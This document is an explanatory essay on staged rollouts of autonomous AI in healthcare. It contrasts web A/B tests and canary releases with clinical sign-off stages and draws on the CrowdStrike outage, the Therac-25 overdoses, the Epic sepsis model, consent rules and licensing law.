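# Why healthcare tolerates less trial and error, and how autonomous AI is introduced in stages

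## How software is tried out on its users, and what a staged rollout is

Companies improve most online software by trial and error, learning whether it works from real use and correcting it after it fails. This suits a shopping site. If a new version has a broken "Buy" button, some customers give up, the company loses sales for an hour, and an engineer restores the old version. Trial and error is poorly suited to software that prescribes drugs, because its mistakes can injure people. If an AI system renews a prescription for a blood thinner that the patient's cardiologist stopped last week, the patient may bleed internally, and restoring the old software won't help them.

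Hospitals and companies that want AI systems to take actions in patient care therefore use a slower method called a staged rollout. They introduce the system in steps, each with more users or less supervision than the last, and set conditions for moving to the next one. Software companies also stage many of their releases.

### How a change to a website reaches its users

A team that wants to know whether a new checkout page is better than the current one can run an A/B test. The site's software randomly assigns visitors to the current page (A) or the new one (B), and the team compares the two groups on sales, clicks or other measures. Because chance alone decides who sees which page, a large difference between the groups most likely comes from the page. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) report in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* that several large companies, including Microsoft, Amazon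 and Google, each run more than 10,000 such tests a year. Across Microsoft, they report, about a third of the tested ideas help, a third make no difference and a third do harm. A large share of these tests therefore give some users a worse product for a while. Companies accept this because the worse page is usually only slightly less useful, and users stop seeing it when the test ends.

A team usually shows a new version to a small share of its users first. In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) describe a "ramp-up" at LinkedIn, in which the new version's share of traffic grows in steps to 100%. They saw some teams waste weeks on a safe change and others widen a test before they knew enough to judge the change.

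Engineers use A/B tests mainly to learn whether a change is better, and they use much the same set-up, called a canary release, to learn whether a new version is broken. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds sooner than it did people. The team sends a small share of traffic to the new version (the canary), keeps the rest on the old one (the control), and compares the two for a limited time. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If the team releases it to everyone, the overall failure rate is 20%. If the team sends it only 5% of traffic, the overall rate is 20% × 5%, or 1%, and the team learns about the same fault with a twentieth as many failed requests.

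Most of the monitoring in a staged rollout is automated. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a change typically goes first to a test environment that imitates live traffic, then to a few machines or one small region, then to progressively more. Between stages, an automatic health check compares, for example, the error rate on machines with the change against the rate on matched machines without it. A fixed limit ("errors must stay below 1%") is simpler, but traffic varies by hour and weekday, and a comparison accounts for this because the variation affects both groups. When a check fails, most of Meta's release systems perform a rollback, returning the software to its previous version, while others pause and call an engineer.

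These checks have weaknesses that will matter for healthcare. Engineers stop investigating a check that keeps raising false alarms, and Meta spent a year reducing its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Test traffic can also be unrepresentative. Google warns that a canary released at a quiet hour will probably miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Other faults take time to appear, though in this literature the delay is often only a matter of hours. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) deals with programs that slowly run out of memory, so that one device crashes within minutes and another after hours. Its method lets a team look at the results as often as it likes without increasing the risk of a false alarm. In a real canary test, with devices split 50/50, the method showed the rise in crashes almost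 immediately.

Canary releases don't catch everything. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents. They also have less theory behind them when the release is an AI model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that if the incoming data are changing, the comparison has no stable baseline, and the same change may have corrupted the new model.

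How much failure should a team accept in exchange for releasing quickly? Many engineering teams answer with an error budget, an agreed amount of failure that they may spend. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, a sample policy from Google for an online game, defines it as 1 minus the reliability target. With a target of 99.9%, the budget is 0.1%. In time, that comes to:

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43,200 minutes

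43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes of complete failure

In the canary example, a fault that breaks 20% of requests would use up the 43.2-minute budget in 3 hours and 36 minutes if it reached all traffic, but would take three days if staging confined it to 5%, assuming steady traffic. Under Thurgood's policy, releases go ahead while budget remains. A team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts all releases except urgent fixes until the service is back on target. Any team must also write up the causes of a single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. The scheme works because failed requests, unlike bleeds, are much alike and users can usually retry them.

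### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers. The company released new versions of the program in stages, first internally, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It also sent out small data files that configure the program to detect new kinds of attack, but these were not staged and customers could not delay them. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, later said the company had been sending 10 to 12 of these files a day, most of them to all customers at once, Techstrong.it reported.

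At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, one such file began crashing the machines that received it. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file required the program to examine a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read past the end of the list, Windows crashed.

The fault had been in the program since February. Earlier files had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the 21st position, so the program never had to check that input. The tests used the same wildcard, and the automatic validator assumed that there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the successful earlier releases, four of them between March and April, among the company's reasons for trusting the new files. None of those releases had exercised the faulty part of the program, so their success was no evidence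 that it worked. Anyone who plans to relax supervision of an AI system after a run of good results faces the same problem.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's count, the file had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of all Windows devices (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike*). The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that day that some hospitals were delaying, diverting or canceling clinical procedures. The rollback stopped the spread, but it could not repair machines already stuck in a loop of restarts, and hospital staff had to restore systems by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online ten days later.

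CrowdStrike fixed the counting error, added tests for it, and concluded that every such file should go out in stages. New files now go to a canary group first and then to successively wider "rings" of customers. The company waits at each ring to gather data and rolls the file back if something looks wrong. Customers also gained control over when and where the files arrive. *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can now lock machines to a particular version, and that the program detects repeated crashes and switches the machine to a safe mode. All this is the company's own account, but the case for staging here is strong. Staging would not have removed the bug, but the first ring would very probably have exposed it, because it crashed Windows the next time the program ran the faulty comparison.

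### From advice to action in a clinic

Much of the AI in clinics gives advice. It drafts a note or flags a risk, and a clinician decides what to do. An agentic AI system carries out a task over several steps and acts on other systems, for example by placing an order or sending a prescription. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) compares AI that advises to a navigation app that suggests routes, and agentic AI to a robotaxi that drives the passenger there. The article also treats an agent's ability to update itself as part of the idea, but that is a separate property, because a model that never changes can still send a prescription.

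A prescription renewal, the kind of task that Utah's prescribing pilots handle, shows the difference. A patient on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust according to regular blood tests, might have five tablets left and ask for more. An advisory tool would collect the relevant parts of her record and suggest a renewal. Her doctor would read the suggestion, perhaps open her chart, and then decide whether to sign a prescription, and the clinic would send nothing out unless the doctor signed.

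An agentic system could take the same request through these steps:

1. It matches the request to the patient and to the existing prescription.
2. It retrieves her current medicines, dose, latest blood test and kidney function from the record.
3. It asks her about new symptoms or medicines and compares everything with the clinic's rules.
4. It either decides to renew or escalates. Escalation means handing the case to a clinician because the system is uncertain or the case falls outside the permitted scope. A missing blood test might be a hard stop, a condition under which the system must not proceed and must escalate.
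5. It writes the prescription and transmits it to the pharmacy.
6. The pharmacist dispenses the tablets, and the patient takes them.

The clinic has kept sign-off if a qualified person approves the decision between steps 4 and 5. A renewal that takes effect without this approval is autonomous.

Now suppose that her cardiologist stopped the warfarin this morning and the system's copy of the record dates from last night. Every later step can run exactly as designed, and the pharmacy still receives a valid-looking prescription for a drug that she should no longer take. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centers, lists action on stale data among the typical failures of such systems. It also identifies what makes them dangerous: the delay between an action and its discovery, which grows with autonomy. A doctor reading a bad suggestion has a chance to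 stop it before anything happens. A doctor reading a log next week may be reading about tablets that the patient has already swallowed. (The chapter would require a person's approval for every clinical order, a stricter line than some pilots draw.)

### The order of stages in healthcare

A staged rollout lets a clinic approach step 5 gradually. The usual order, for a system that will eventually act by itself, looks like this:

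| Stage | What the AI system does | What clinicians do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | Handles only a named set of cases, such as renewals of a few drugs | Choose the set, and deal with everything outside it |
| Silent trial | Runs on live patient data, with its output hidden from those giving care | Treat patients as usual |
| Sign-off | Proposes a decision | Approve or reject each decision before it takes effect |
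| Retrospective review | Acts autonomously | Check every decision after it has taken effect |
| Sampled review | Acts autonomously | Check only a fraction of the decisions |

The system's scope stays limited at every stage, though the limit may widen later. To move to the next stage, the system must meet an advancement criterion, such as a set level of concordance. Concordance is the share of cases in which the AI system and a reviewing clinician reach the same decision. The biggest change is the move from sign-off to retrospective review. Under sign-off, a harmful renewal requires the system to be wrong and the clinician to miss the error, whereas under retrospective review the system's error is enough unless the pharmacist or the patient notices it.

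No single standard sets this order. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists five published schemes, each with three to seven phases. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for AI that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs: tests on past data, tests on data from other places and periods, a silent trial, early clinical use, a randomized trial and continued surveillance. Silent trials appear often in this literature, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how clinical AI fares after development, cites a finding that researchers use the term inconsistently and have no formal guidance for running one. The later rows of the table have less support. The phases in these schemes cover development, testing, deployment and monitoring, and none is a point at which clinicians stop approving individual decisions.

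*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) bases its phased framework for medical AI on drug testing. In both, exposure grows as evidence accumulates. In phase 1 of a drug's testing, researchers give it to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to study safety and dose. In phase 2 they give it to patients with the disease and look for early signs of benefit. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a much larger group, usually assigning patients at random. In phase 4 they follow patients after approval.

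Staged AI rollouts differ from drug trials in a few ways. Software has the advantage of a silent trial, which is impossible for a drug because nobody can learn what it does to patients until someone takes it. Patient numbers also mean something different for AI. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts to AI a framework for testing new surgical techniques, does not tie stages to a fixed number of patients, because developers may have trained an algorithm on millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live care. Finally, the later drug phases widen access to the drug but still require a doctor to prescribe it, whereas the later stages of an AI rollout remove the doctor's check.

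The most serious gap in the five-stage order is the missing control group, since no stage corresponds to phase 3. Silent trials and clinicians' reviews show whether the system decides as clinicians do, but a system that does could still leave patients no better off, or somewhat worse off, than ordinary care would. The atrial fibrillation proposal fills this gap with a randomized trial. Leaving out the trial saves a good deal of time and money because, as *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research* notes, health studies often depend on research infrastructure separate from everyday care, while technology companies build their experiments into the product.

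## Why errors in care are costly to learn from

Errors in patient care are costly to learn from for several separate reasons, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another.

Errors in care can cause severe harm, but severe harm isn't always permanent. An allergic reaction can kill, yet adrenaline given in time usually leaves the patient well within days. Some antibiotics can cause hearing loss that is much less dramatic but permanent. A clinic can prepare for the allergic reaction by keeping adrenaline in the room, but it has to prevent the hearing loss because it can't reverse it.

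Harm can also be slow or hidden. A patient on too little blood-pressure medicine may feel fine for years before having a stroke. Because patients are often ill already, a death caused by the wrong drug can be mistaken for one caused by the disease.

A faulty AI model repeats its mistake whenever it receives the same data, possibly in hundreds of clinics on the same day. A doctor who misremembers a dose makes the mistake only with her own patients, and a pharmacist who knows the correct dose may notice.

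### Counting errors before withdrawal

A simple formula shows how scale and slow discovery combine:

serious errors before withdrawal = cases per day × serious error rate × days until withdrawal

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 renewals a day and makes a serious error in 0.1% of them. If the clinic finds the fault and withdraws the system within an hour, the expected number of serious errors is:

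1,000 × 0.001 × 1/24 ≈ 0.04

If it takes 90 days, the number is:

1,000 × 0.001 × 90 = 90

The fault is the same in both cases. The formula assumes a constant error rate, though rates can drift. It also counts errors rather than injuries.

If staff recognized every serious error at once, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within three days. If they recognized and reported only one in a hundred, the first report would take 100 days on average, and by then the fault would have reached about 100 patients. Actual reporting rates have been that low. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, cite a 1980s US government study that found the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

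Starting small helps when it reduces the number of errors that occur before anyone notices the problem. If the harm takes 90 days to show regardless of the number of patients, handling 50 cases a day instead of 1,000 cuts the expected errors in that time from 90 to 4.5. But if the clinic needs, say, five reports before it sees a pattern, the reports arrive more slowly with a smaller release, and about as many patients suffer errors first. That clinic needs better detection, such as a check of every decision, more than a smaller release.

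### The value of waiting

Economists have studied irreversible choices in another setting, the development of wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that people have an extra reason to leave land alone for now if they may later learn more about its worth, because nobody can restore it once it is developed. The OECD, which credits the idea to them and to Henry (1974), defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

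The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system. Suppose a clinic gains 10 arbitrary units by releasing a system that works, and the system has a 0.9 probability of working. A perfect test subtracts 2 units, and a clinic that tests first releases the system only if it works.

| Choice | Failure costs an irreversible 100 | Failure is reversible at a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |
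| Test first | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

The clinic should test first only if failure is irreversible. A perfect test would then be worth up to 9, because without it the clinic's best choice is to do nothing, compared with only 0.5 if failure is reversible. So a web company can reasonably skip a test that a hospital should insist on, even if both are equally confident in their software.

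Even a test that caught only half of the failures would make waiting worth 2 in the irreversible case. The harm also does not have to be irreversible, since testing beats immediate release whenever the loss from a failure exceeds 20.

A bigger difficulty is that some information may appear only when the system is used. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about medical AI does arrive that way, from a silent trial or from another hospital's experience. But a clinic may have to use the system to find out, for example, whether patients answer its questions honestly when they want a refill. If the clinic waits for such facts, it loses any benefit the system would have brought in the meantime and learns nothing, so at some point it has to try the system on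 a scale where it can tolerate failure.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumors with either an electron beam or X-rays. X-ray treatment required a beam current about 100 times stronger, with equipment in the beam's path to convert and weaken it, so a wrong setting could be extremely dangerous. Earlier models had independent hardware that blocked unsafe settings, but in the Therac-25 AECL left much of this job to the software.

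Eleven of the machines were installed in the US and Canada, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is around 200 rads. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files:

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Early explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | Her disease or a normal reaction | Lost her breast and the use of her arm |
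| Hamilton, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch | Died of her cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown | "Cause unknown" | Surgery, skin grafts and minor disability |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An electric shock | Paralyzed; died five months later |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 | An overdose | Died three weeks later |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Beam on with the equipment in the wrong position | Died in April, already terminally ill |

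For a long time, the people involved learned very little from the many errors that occurred. In Marietta, the doctors had never seen an overdose of that size and kept sending the patient back for more treatment on the same machine. In Yakima, staff X-rayed a patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin. The machine also gave false feedback. During the first Tyler accident, the console showed that only 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered, so the operator pressed the key to continue.

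AECL drew the wrong lesson from the second accident, in Hamilton. It could not reproduce the failure, suspected a switch, redesigned it, and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more probable cause. Staff in Yakima later cited AECL's claim as a reason they had not suspected an overdose. AECL also told hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar injuries.

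Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, found the cause there by working with the operator until they could reproduce the error. She had typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electron. If an operator made this correction quickly enough, the software could leave the data-entry stage before acting on the change. The fault was therefore more likely to occur with experienced operators, who typed fast. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

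The 1987 accident had a different software cause. The program checked the position of the equipment in the beam's path only when a counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment. As with the CrowdStrike file, a long run of successes provided little evidence about a condition that had not occurred in any of them.

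The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 but let clinics keep using it under interim instructions. In February 1987, 20 months after the first overdose, it told AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine use. According to AECL, changes it had planned after Tyler but not yet installed would have prevented the last accident.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same data-entry bug. At the University of Chicago, new students kept blowing the machine's fuses by editing prescriptions in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because independent circuits stopped the beam. A clinic can tolerate much more trial and error when something outside the software limits the harm a mistake can do.

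This is one extreme case, famous because it went so badly, and we can't infer from it how often medical software fails. Leveson and Turner also had no access to AECL's detailed development records, and could not establish which software errors, if any, caused the first three accidents.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Therac-25 severely injured a handful of people. The worry with the Epic Sepsis Model is that it is weak, very widely used, and makes mistakes that leave almost no evidence.

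Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts clinicians when the score is high, but takes no action itself.

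In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than its developer had reported.

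Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model, with alerts set at a score of 6, missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight flags were false alarms. Clinicians had often started treatment promptly without the model, so its alerts might have helped only the 183 patients with sepsis it flagged who had not received timely antibiotics.

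Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could score well by flagging patients whom a doctor had already begun treating. Results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good) in outside evaluations.

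A study like Michigan's took about three years to appear because a missed alert produces no event for anyone to report. The patient gets sicker, as patients with infections sometimes do, and a doctor either notices or doesn't. The failure shows only when someone compares the model's scores with outcomes over thousands of hospital stays. For the same reason, nobody can say how many patients the model harmed, if it harmed any. The Michigan study measured accuracy, and many of the patients the model missed may have received good care anyway.

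Epic released a second version in 2022 that defined sepsis differently and could be tuned to each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with the old version running in the background. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

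So trial and error eventually produced a better model, although the 2026 study wasn't designed to show whether it saves lives. The correction has spread slowly. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. CrowdStrike, by contrast, withdrew its file in 78 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts, and turning off a system that is part of the routine has its own drawbacks.

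### Other sectors

| Sector | Who bears the harm | Is it reversible? | How soon does it show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web software | Users and the company | Usually | Minutes to hours |
| Consumer finance | Borrowers and account holders | Often, with money; a lost home is harder | Days to years, and sometimes never |
| Aviation | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | Not after a fatal crash | At once for a crash; years for a hidden defect |
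| Healthcare | Patients | Sometimes | Minutes to years, often disguised as illness |

Hidden feedback also occurs outside healthcare. A lender whose software wrongly refuses a loan never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it. But the lender can usually compensate a customer who proves a mistake.

Some sectors, such as aviation, are stricter than healthcare. Aviation authorities certify an airliner's design, including its flight software, before it carries paying passengers. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, authorities grounded the model worldwide. The Therac-25, by comparison, stayed in routine use for ten months after the second Tyler overdose. Errors can also be harder to recognize in healthcare, because harm from treatment can be mistaken for the patient's existing illness, while a plane crash is obvious. Airlines and manufacturers still learn from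 errors, but they try to confine as many as possible to simulators and test flights.

### What caution costs

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that forbidding trials also causes deaths. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. Nobody can prove that a new thing will cause no harm, so the rule forbids everything new, and people remain exposed to risks that new things would have reduced. First models are rarely reliable and become safer as users find their faults, so fewer trials also leave more faults uncorrected. He preferred to guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms, and to rely on "resilience", the capacity to recover, for the rest.

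In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance but argues that resilience is usually the better strategy.

If a hospital demands proof that an AI system will never make a serious error, Wildavsky's objection seems right. It has much less force against a staged rollout, which allows errors but tries to keep them few. His argument also relies on trials being small and numerous. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his book, describes large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown, some of whom come to harm while society learns from them. One model running in hundreds of hospitals is a single, very large trial. Wildavsky himself wanted to spread risks rather than concentrate them, and wrote that he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry. Resilience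 also requires people to notice harm and identify its cause, which is what went wrong with the Therac-25. Learning from errors can also be unfair, because the patient who suffers an early error is seldom the one who benefits from the lesson. This is one reason for requiring consent to research.

Still, delay has a price, and the harm formula can estimate it. Say 1,000 patients a day would use a renewal system, and 0.05% of them would otherwise come to serious harm because their prescriptions lapsed. Waiting 90 days then costs:

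1,000 × 0.0005 × 90 = 45 serious harms

If the system has a 10% chance of containing the fault described earlier, and that fault would go unnoticed for 90 days, releasing it now would lead to an average of 10% × 90 = 9 serious errors. On these invented figures, the clinic shouldn't wait. If lapses seriously harm only 0.005% of patients, waiting would lead to 4.5 serious errors, so it is the better choice.

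In a memorandum on an AI prescription-renewal pilot that it oversees, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. It also says that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. If slow renewals caused even 1% of those deaths, that would be 1,250 a year, but the real share is hard to find.

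But the 125,000 figure is a poor guide to what faster renewals would achieve. The figure, which the Office takes from another publication, describes an association. People who take their tablets regularly tend to look after themselves in other ways too, so some of the difference in deaths isn't due to the tablets. Many people also miss doses because they forget, or stop because of side effects or cost, and faster renewals won't help most of them.

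Diagnostic errors support a similar argument for AI that helps doctors diagnose. Missed and late diagnoses certainly kill people, but the number is uncertain because researchers often rely on reviewers who already know how the case ended, which makes the right diagnosis look more obvious than it was. A count of doctors' errors also doesn't show how many of them an AI system would prevent, or how many new errors it would add. Both sets of estimates show that ordinary care is not a safe baseline, but they don't show that releasing a particular system early would save lives.

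### The trial and error that medicine already accepts

Doctors often adjust doses by trial and error. With warfarin, each change is small, and a blood test usually reveals a wrong dose before it does harm. Doctors readily accept trial and error under these conditions, which are similar to those of a good canary release in software.

Off-label prescribing is hard to reconcile with the idea that healthcare tolerates less trial and error. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but American doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others, sometimes on weak evidence. Often nobody collects the results, so patients bear the risk and doctors learn little from the errors. Refills can also rest on limited evidence. The Utah Office notes that most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill of many long-term medicines from the dispensing history alone when they can't reach the prescriber. It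 concedes that a pharmacist who talks to the patient, and may know them, has information that an AI chat lacks. In these cases the system tolerates uncertainty because a licensed person is responsible for each decision.

No American agency approves new operations the way the FDA approves new drugs, and early patients may do worse while surgeons learn the technique. That harm can be severe and permanent, so severity and permanence alone can't explain why an AI system should face stricter limits, and scale is a better reason. A surgeon using a flawed technique operates on one patient at a time and usually sees that patient again, but a faulty update to a prescribing system could reach every clinic that uses it before the first patient comes back.

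## The duties and laws that limit trials on patients

A software company can decide on its own to test a new checkout page on its customers, but anyone who wants to test an AI system on patients may first need the agreement of an ethics board, the patients, a licensing authority and a device regulator. These requirements developed separately and affect different steps of a staged rollout.

### Consent and ethical review

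From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis. It withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure. After the press exposed the study, Congress set up a commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) gave three principles for research on people. Respect for persons means people choose for themselves whether to take part. Beneficence means researchers keep the risks low and justify them by the likely benefits. Justice means one group shouldn't bear the risks of research that mainly helps another.

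The Common Rule, a regulation that most US federal agencies share, turns these principles into a procedure. Before anyone takes part in a study, the researchers' plan must be approved by an institutional review board, a committee that includes at least one non-scientist. Participants normally give informed consent. Changes to the plan also need the board's approval, unless participants face an immediate hazard.

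A team that rolls out an AI system as research therefore has to write down the rollout stages and its plan for safety monitoring before involving the first patient. It also can't revise and re-release the system daily, as a web team would, without going back to the review board.

The consent rule is a practical reason for the team to begin with a silent trial. A board may waive consent if a study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not harm patients' rights or welfare. Silent trials usually qualify, because clinicians don't see the output, so it can't change anyone's care, and the main risk is a breach of privacy. A board will find it harder to waive consent once clinicians see the output, and harder still once the system sends prescriptions by itself.

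The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki allows a doctor to try an unproven treatment on a patient when proven ones are inadequate, provided the doctor seeks expert advice and the patient consents. The latest revision, from October 2024, adds that nobody may use this allowance to avoid the protections for research participants. The Declaration isn't law, but ethics committees and medical journals rely on it. A hospital that called its first autonomous prescriptions "innovative care" and then published the results would have trouble reconciling that with the new wording.

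Whether a rollout needs approval from a review board depends on whether it counts as research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that changes its own procedures to improve its own service is doing quality improvement, which needs no such approval, although it can look identical to research to the patient.

A dispute over a checklist showed how awkward it is to separate research from improving care. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, had cut bloodstream infections from catheters by up to 66% using a short list of known precautions such as handwashing. In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections found that the project had been research and should have had fuller review. After an outcry, the office said in 2008 that hospitals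 could keep using the checklist without board review because they were now simply improving care, although the project that measured whether it worked had needed that review.

The same thing can happen with AI. A hospital that buys a system and switches it on for everyone will probably call this an operational decision. If it randomly assigns patients to the system or to ordinary care and publishes the comparison, it is almost certainly doing research, which carries heavier duties even though this rollout is more informative.

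The Common Rule is also limited to research that the federal government conducts or funds, although many universities apply it more widely. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether the change affected the emotional tone of their own posts. The Common Rule did not require a review board's approval because Facebook was a private company using its own money. A privately funded health company may not need that approval either, unless what it is testing falls under the authority of the FDA, which has its own consent and ethics rules for studies of medical products.

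### Do people object to the experiment or to its contents?

Some resistance to trials on patients comes from the public. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, asked people to judge a decision-maker who gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or randomly assigned people to A or B to find out which worked better. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions when inserting catheters. The director could print the precautions on their badges, hang them on a poster, or test the badge against the poster.

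Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often rated a test comparing two policies as less appropriate than either policy alone. The studies covered nine areas, including healthcare and the design of self-driving cars. The effect was just as strong among people with more education and scientific knowledge as among those with less, and it also appeared among professionals in the relevant fields. Some participants seemed to think that experts should already know what works, or that a test needs consent when a universal policy doesn't, but no single explanation accounted for the result.

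Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied in *The Minimum Mean Paradox* (2019) that averages can produce this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose two people rate each option from 1 to 5, and each judges an experiment by whichever of its policies they like less:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Second person | 2 | 5 | 2 |
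| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The experiment has the lowest average rating, but each person dislikes it exactly as much as the policy they already disliked. In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky and colleagues found in their own studies of corporate experiments that people did not rate an experiment below its worst condition.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need each person to rate all three options. Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues (2020) collected such ratings in five preregistered studies with 1,955 participants, and found that people often disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies in it. Some of the aversion therefore seems to be real, though the earlier averages can't show how much. All of these participants judged short written scenarios, and patients whose doctor asks them to join a trial may react differently.

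The result gives hospitals a bad incentive. A hospital may get fewer complaints if it gives an untested AI system to all its patients than if it gives it to a random half, even though randomizing would provide the control group that most staged rollouts lack.

### Who answers for a decision that no clinician made

American states allow only licensed people to practice medicine, which includes most prescribing. *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Zinsmaster, 2026), a lawyer's account of Utah's first prescription-renewal pilot, identifies the chief legal concern as an AI system doing work that the law reserves for professionals when it makes clinical judgments and prescribes drugs. Without a special exception, licensing law allows software to prepare a renewal but requires a licensed person to decide whether to approve it.

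A license also gives the state a way to discipline doctors. If a doctor prescribes recklessly, the licensing board can restrict or revoke her license. The board can't do this to a model, and it may have little power over the company that built the model.

Malpractice law also favors having a clinician sign off. An injured patient generally has to show that a clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard a competent colleague would have met, and injured her as a result. If a doctor approved the warfarin renewal, the patient knows whom to sue, and the doctor almost certainly carries insurance. If no clinician approved it, her options are uncertain. She could sue the developer for a careless design or a defective product, but American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. She could also sue the clinic for choosing or monitoring the system badly, or a doctor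 whose name is on the prescription.

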